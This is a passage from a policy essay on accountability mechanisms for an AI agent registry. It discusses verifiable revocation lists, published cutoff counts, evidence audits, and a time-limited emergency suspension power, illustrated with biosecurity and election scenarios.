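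The operator could still put unapproved items on a list it had committed to. *Laconic PSI on Authenticated Inputs and Applications* (2025) notes that secure computation normally does not restrict what a dishonest participant enters. Bartusek, Garg and colleagues, in *End-to-End Secure Messaging with Traceability Only for Illegal Content*, address this by letting everyone verify that a hidden list contains only items an outside authority has approved. If the system requires several authorities, an item has to be on all their lists, so a dishonest service would need every authority's help during setup. The researchers suggest that their tools could also hide revocation details in anonymous credential systems, a use much closer to an agent registry.

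Proving that an item is absent from the list works differently. In Apple's design, as Bartusek and colleagues explain it, the server chooses a secret number α and publishes *g*^α, where *g* is a publicly known element of a mathematical group. Nobody can feasibly work out α from this value. A function *H* turns each listed item *x* into an element of the group, and the server publishes *H*(*x*)^α in a table.

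Suppose campaigners want proof that their leaflet *y* is not listed. The server can publish *H*(*y*)^α with a zero-knowledge proof showing that it used the same α, without revealing α. Anyone can then search the table for this value and, if it isn't there, conclude that the leaflet's hash isn't on the list. But the proof covers only that hash. A cropped copy might have a different hash, and campaigners can't check leaflets that haven't been made yet.

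An agent registry could adapt these methods as follows.

| What the registry commits to | What it could prove, and to whom | What would remain unproved |
|---|---|---|
| The full list of cutoffs at a given time | To every service: that all services received the same list | Whether an agent belonged on it |
| Each approving body's signature | To the operator or a court: who approved the cutoff | Whether they read the evidence |
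| The ground for each cutoff | To an auditor: that the published counts match the records | Whether staff chose the right ground |
| A hash of the evidence file | To an auditor: that nobody changed the file afterwards | Whether the evidence was true |

The cryptographic hashes that Thomas and colleagues use miss altered pictures, but they would work better for agents, because an agent's identifier has to be exact anyway. Storage would not be a problem for a bank or cloud provider, since by their formula a million entries take 98 megabytes with one signature each and 226 megabytes with three.

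The right-hand column shows the serious weakness. Thomas and colleagues set aside the question of whether an entry is really harmful, and Scheffler and colleagues acknowledge that technology alone can't fully resolve doubts about the list. The proofs, like the matching itself, work whatever the list contains. Thomas and colleagues include misinformation among the harms a blocklist might cover, although they think few kinds of content currently meet their requirements. They warn of a slippery slope even when users choose such protection.

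Cryptography can therefore make some kinds of widening visible, but someone still has to act on what it reveals. Thomas and colleagues assume that complaints will lead to corrections, which is a large assumption given that Meta's cartoon entry stayed in place through 210 successful appeals. The cryptography can also complicate updates. In the system that Bartusek and colleagues propose, the simplest way to add items is to repeat the setup and send everyone a new public key. That may be acceptable for a list that changes every month, but it is awkward for a registry that has to stop an agent within minutes.

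### Published counts and outside audits

A registry could publish how many agents it cut off on each ground, who asked for the cutoffs, how long they lasted and how many it reversed. Anyone could then see whether most cutoffs had nothing to do with pathogens. Critics of GIFCT's glorification label have used its figures in this way, but GIFCT did not change its practices as a result.

Lawmakers should require the counts from the first day. For over a decade, members of Congress asked US intelligence agencies to estimate how much of Americans' communication they collected under Section 702, but by 2022 the agencies had not found a method they considered satisfactory. Counting takes little work if the registry records the ground and the requester for each cutoff. If there are only two or three cutoffs a year, though, prompt publication could alert a suspect, so the registry might have to delay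 the figures by several months.

Auditors can't tell from counts whether staff applied the grounds correctly, so they would also need to see the evidence. Suppose the registry made 500 cutoffs in a year and 50 did not meet the legal test. An auditor who checked 50 cases at random would have a better than 99% chance of finding at least one that failed the test, assuming the auditor recognised it. The auditor should draw the sample from the list the registry had committed to, so that staff could not leave out awkward cases.

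Auditors could inspect the evidence in private, as Concentrix did with NCMEC's files, but auditing evidence about biological weapons would require scientific expertise and a security clearance. Few people have both, and many of them work for governments or the companies under review. The auditors would also need the power to order an agent restored, since a report alone would not help the agent's owner.

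### An emergency power with a deadline

Approval by several bodies could take most of a day, which is too slow for some attacks. The law could therefore let one body suspend an agent on its own, but only on a listed ground. The suspension would end after six hours unless a second body confirmed it, and after three days unless two of the three bodies approved a full cutoff. The operator would receive the reasons immediately. No body could suspend the agent again on the same evidence. People who played no part in the decision would review every case within a month.

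An invented case shows how this would work. Services in the example check for revoked credentials once an hour.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 02:00 | A DNA supplier reports that an agent's orders could together help someone make a listed pathogen |
| 02:40 | A duty officer suspends the agent |
| 03:40 | By now, every service refuses it |
| 08:00 | The first parcel is due to leave the supplier |
| 08:40 | The suspension ends unless a second body has confirmed it |
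| 16:00 | Two of the three bodies could have reached an ordinary decision |

The emergency power stops the agent within 100 minutes of the report. Under the ordinary procedure, the agent could have kept placing orders for up to 15 hours. But refusing the agent does not cancel its existing orders, so the parcel would still leave at 08:00. The duty officer would also have to ask suppliers to hold those orders, which requires a separate power.

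If the customer proves by 05:00 that it is a licensed vaccine laboratory, it will have lost the use of its agent for a little over two hours. That interruption is tolerable for the sake of stopping a biological attack, provided that a person can take over anything urgent. It would be much harder to justify if the registry used the same power on hundreds of suspected fraudsters a day.

One drawback of the deadline is that a dangerous agent gets its access back if the second body fails to answer by 08:40. Extending the suspension automatically would prevent this, but it would remove the main protection against a careless or dishonest officer. Keeping staff on duty around the clock at all three bodies would be better, but expensive for a mechanism that might have only a few genuine cases a year.

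The same rules work badly during an election. Suppose an officer falsely accuses a campaign's agent of a cyberattack at 18:00 on polling day, and the polls close at 22:00. The suspension would last until midnight unless someone lifted it earlier, and the review would come weeks after the vote. For such cases, the law would need a judge on call who could restore the agent within an hour, and penalties for officers who knowingly misuse the power.

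Emergency powers can also become routine, as GIFCT's exception for the Christchurch attack did. A registry's founding law could require a parliamentary review once emergency suspensions passed a set number in a year, say twenty. A strict cap would be a stronger limit, but the registry might reach it during a real wave of attacks.
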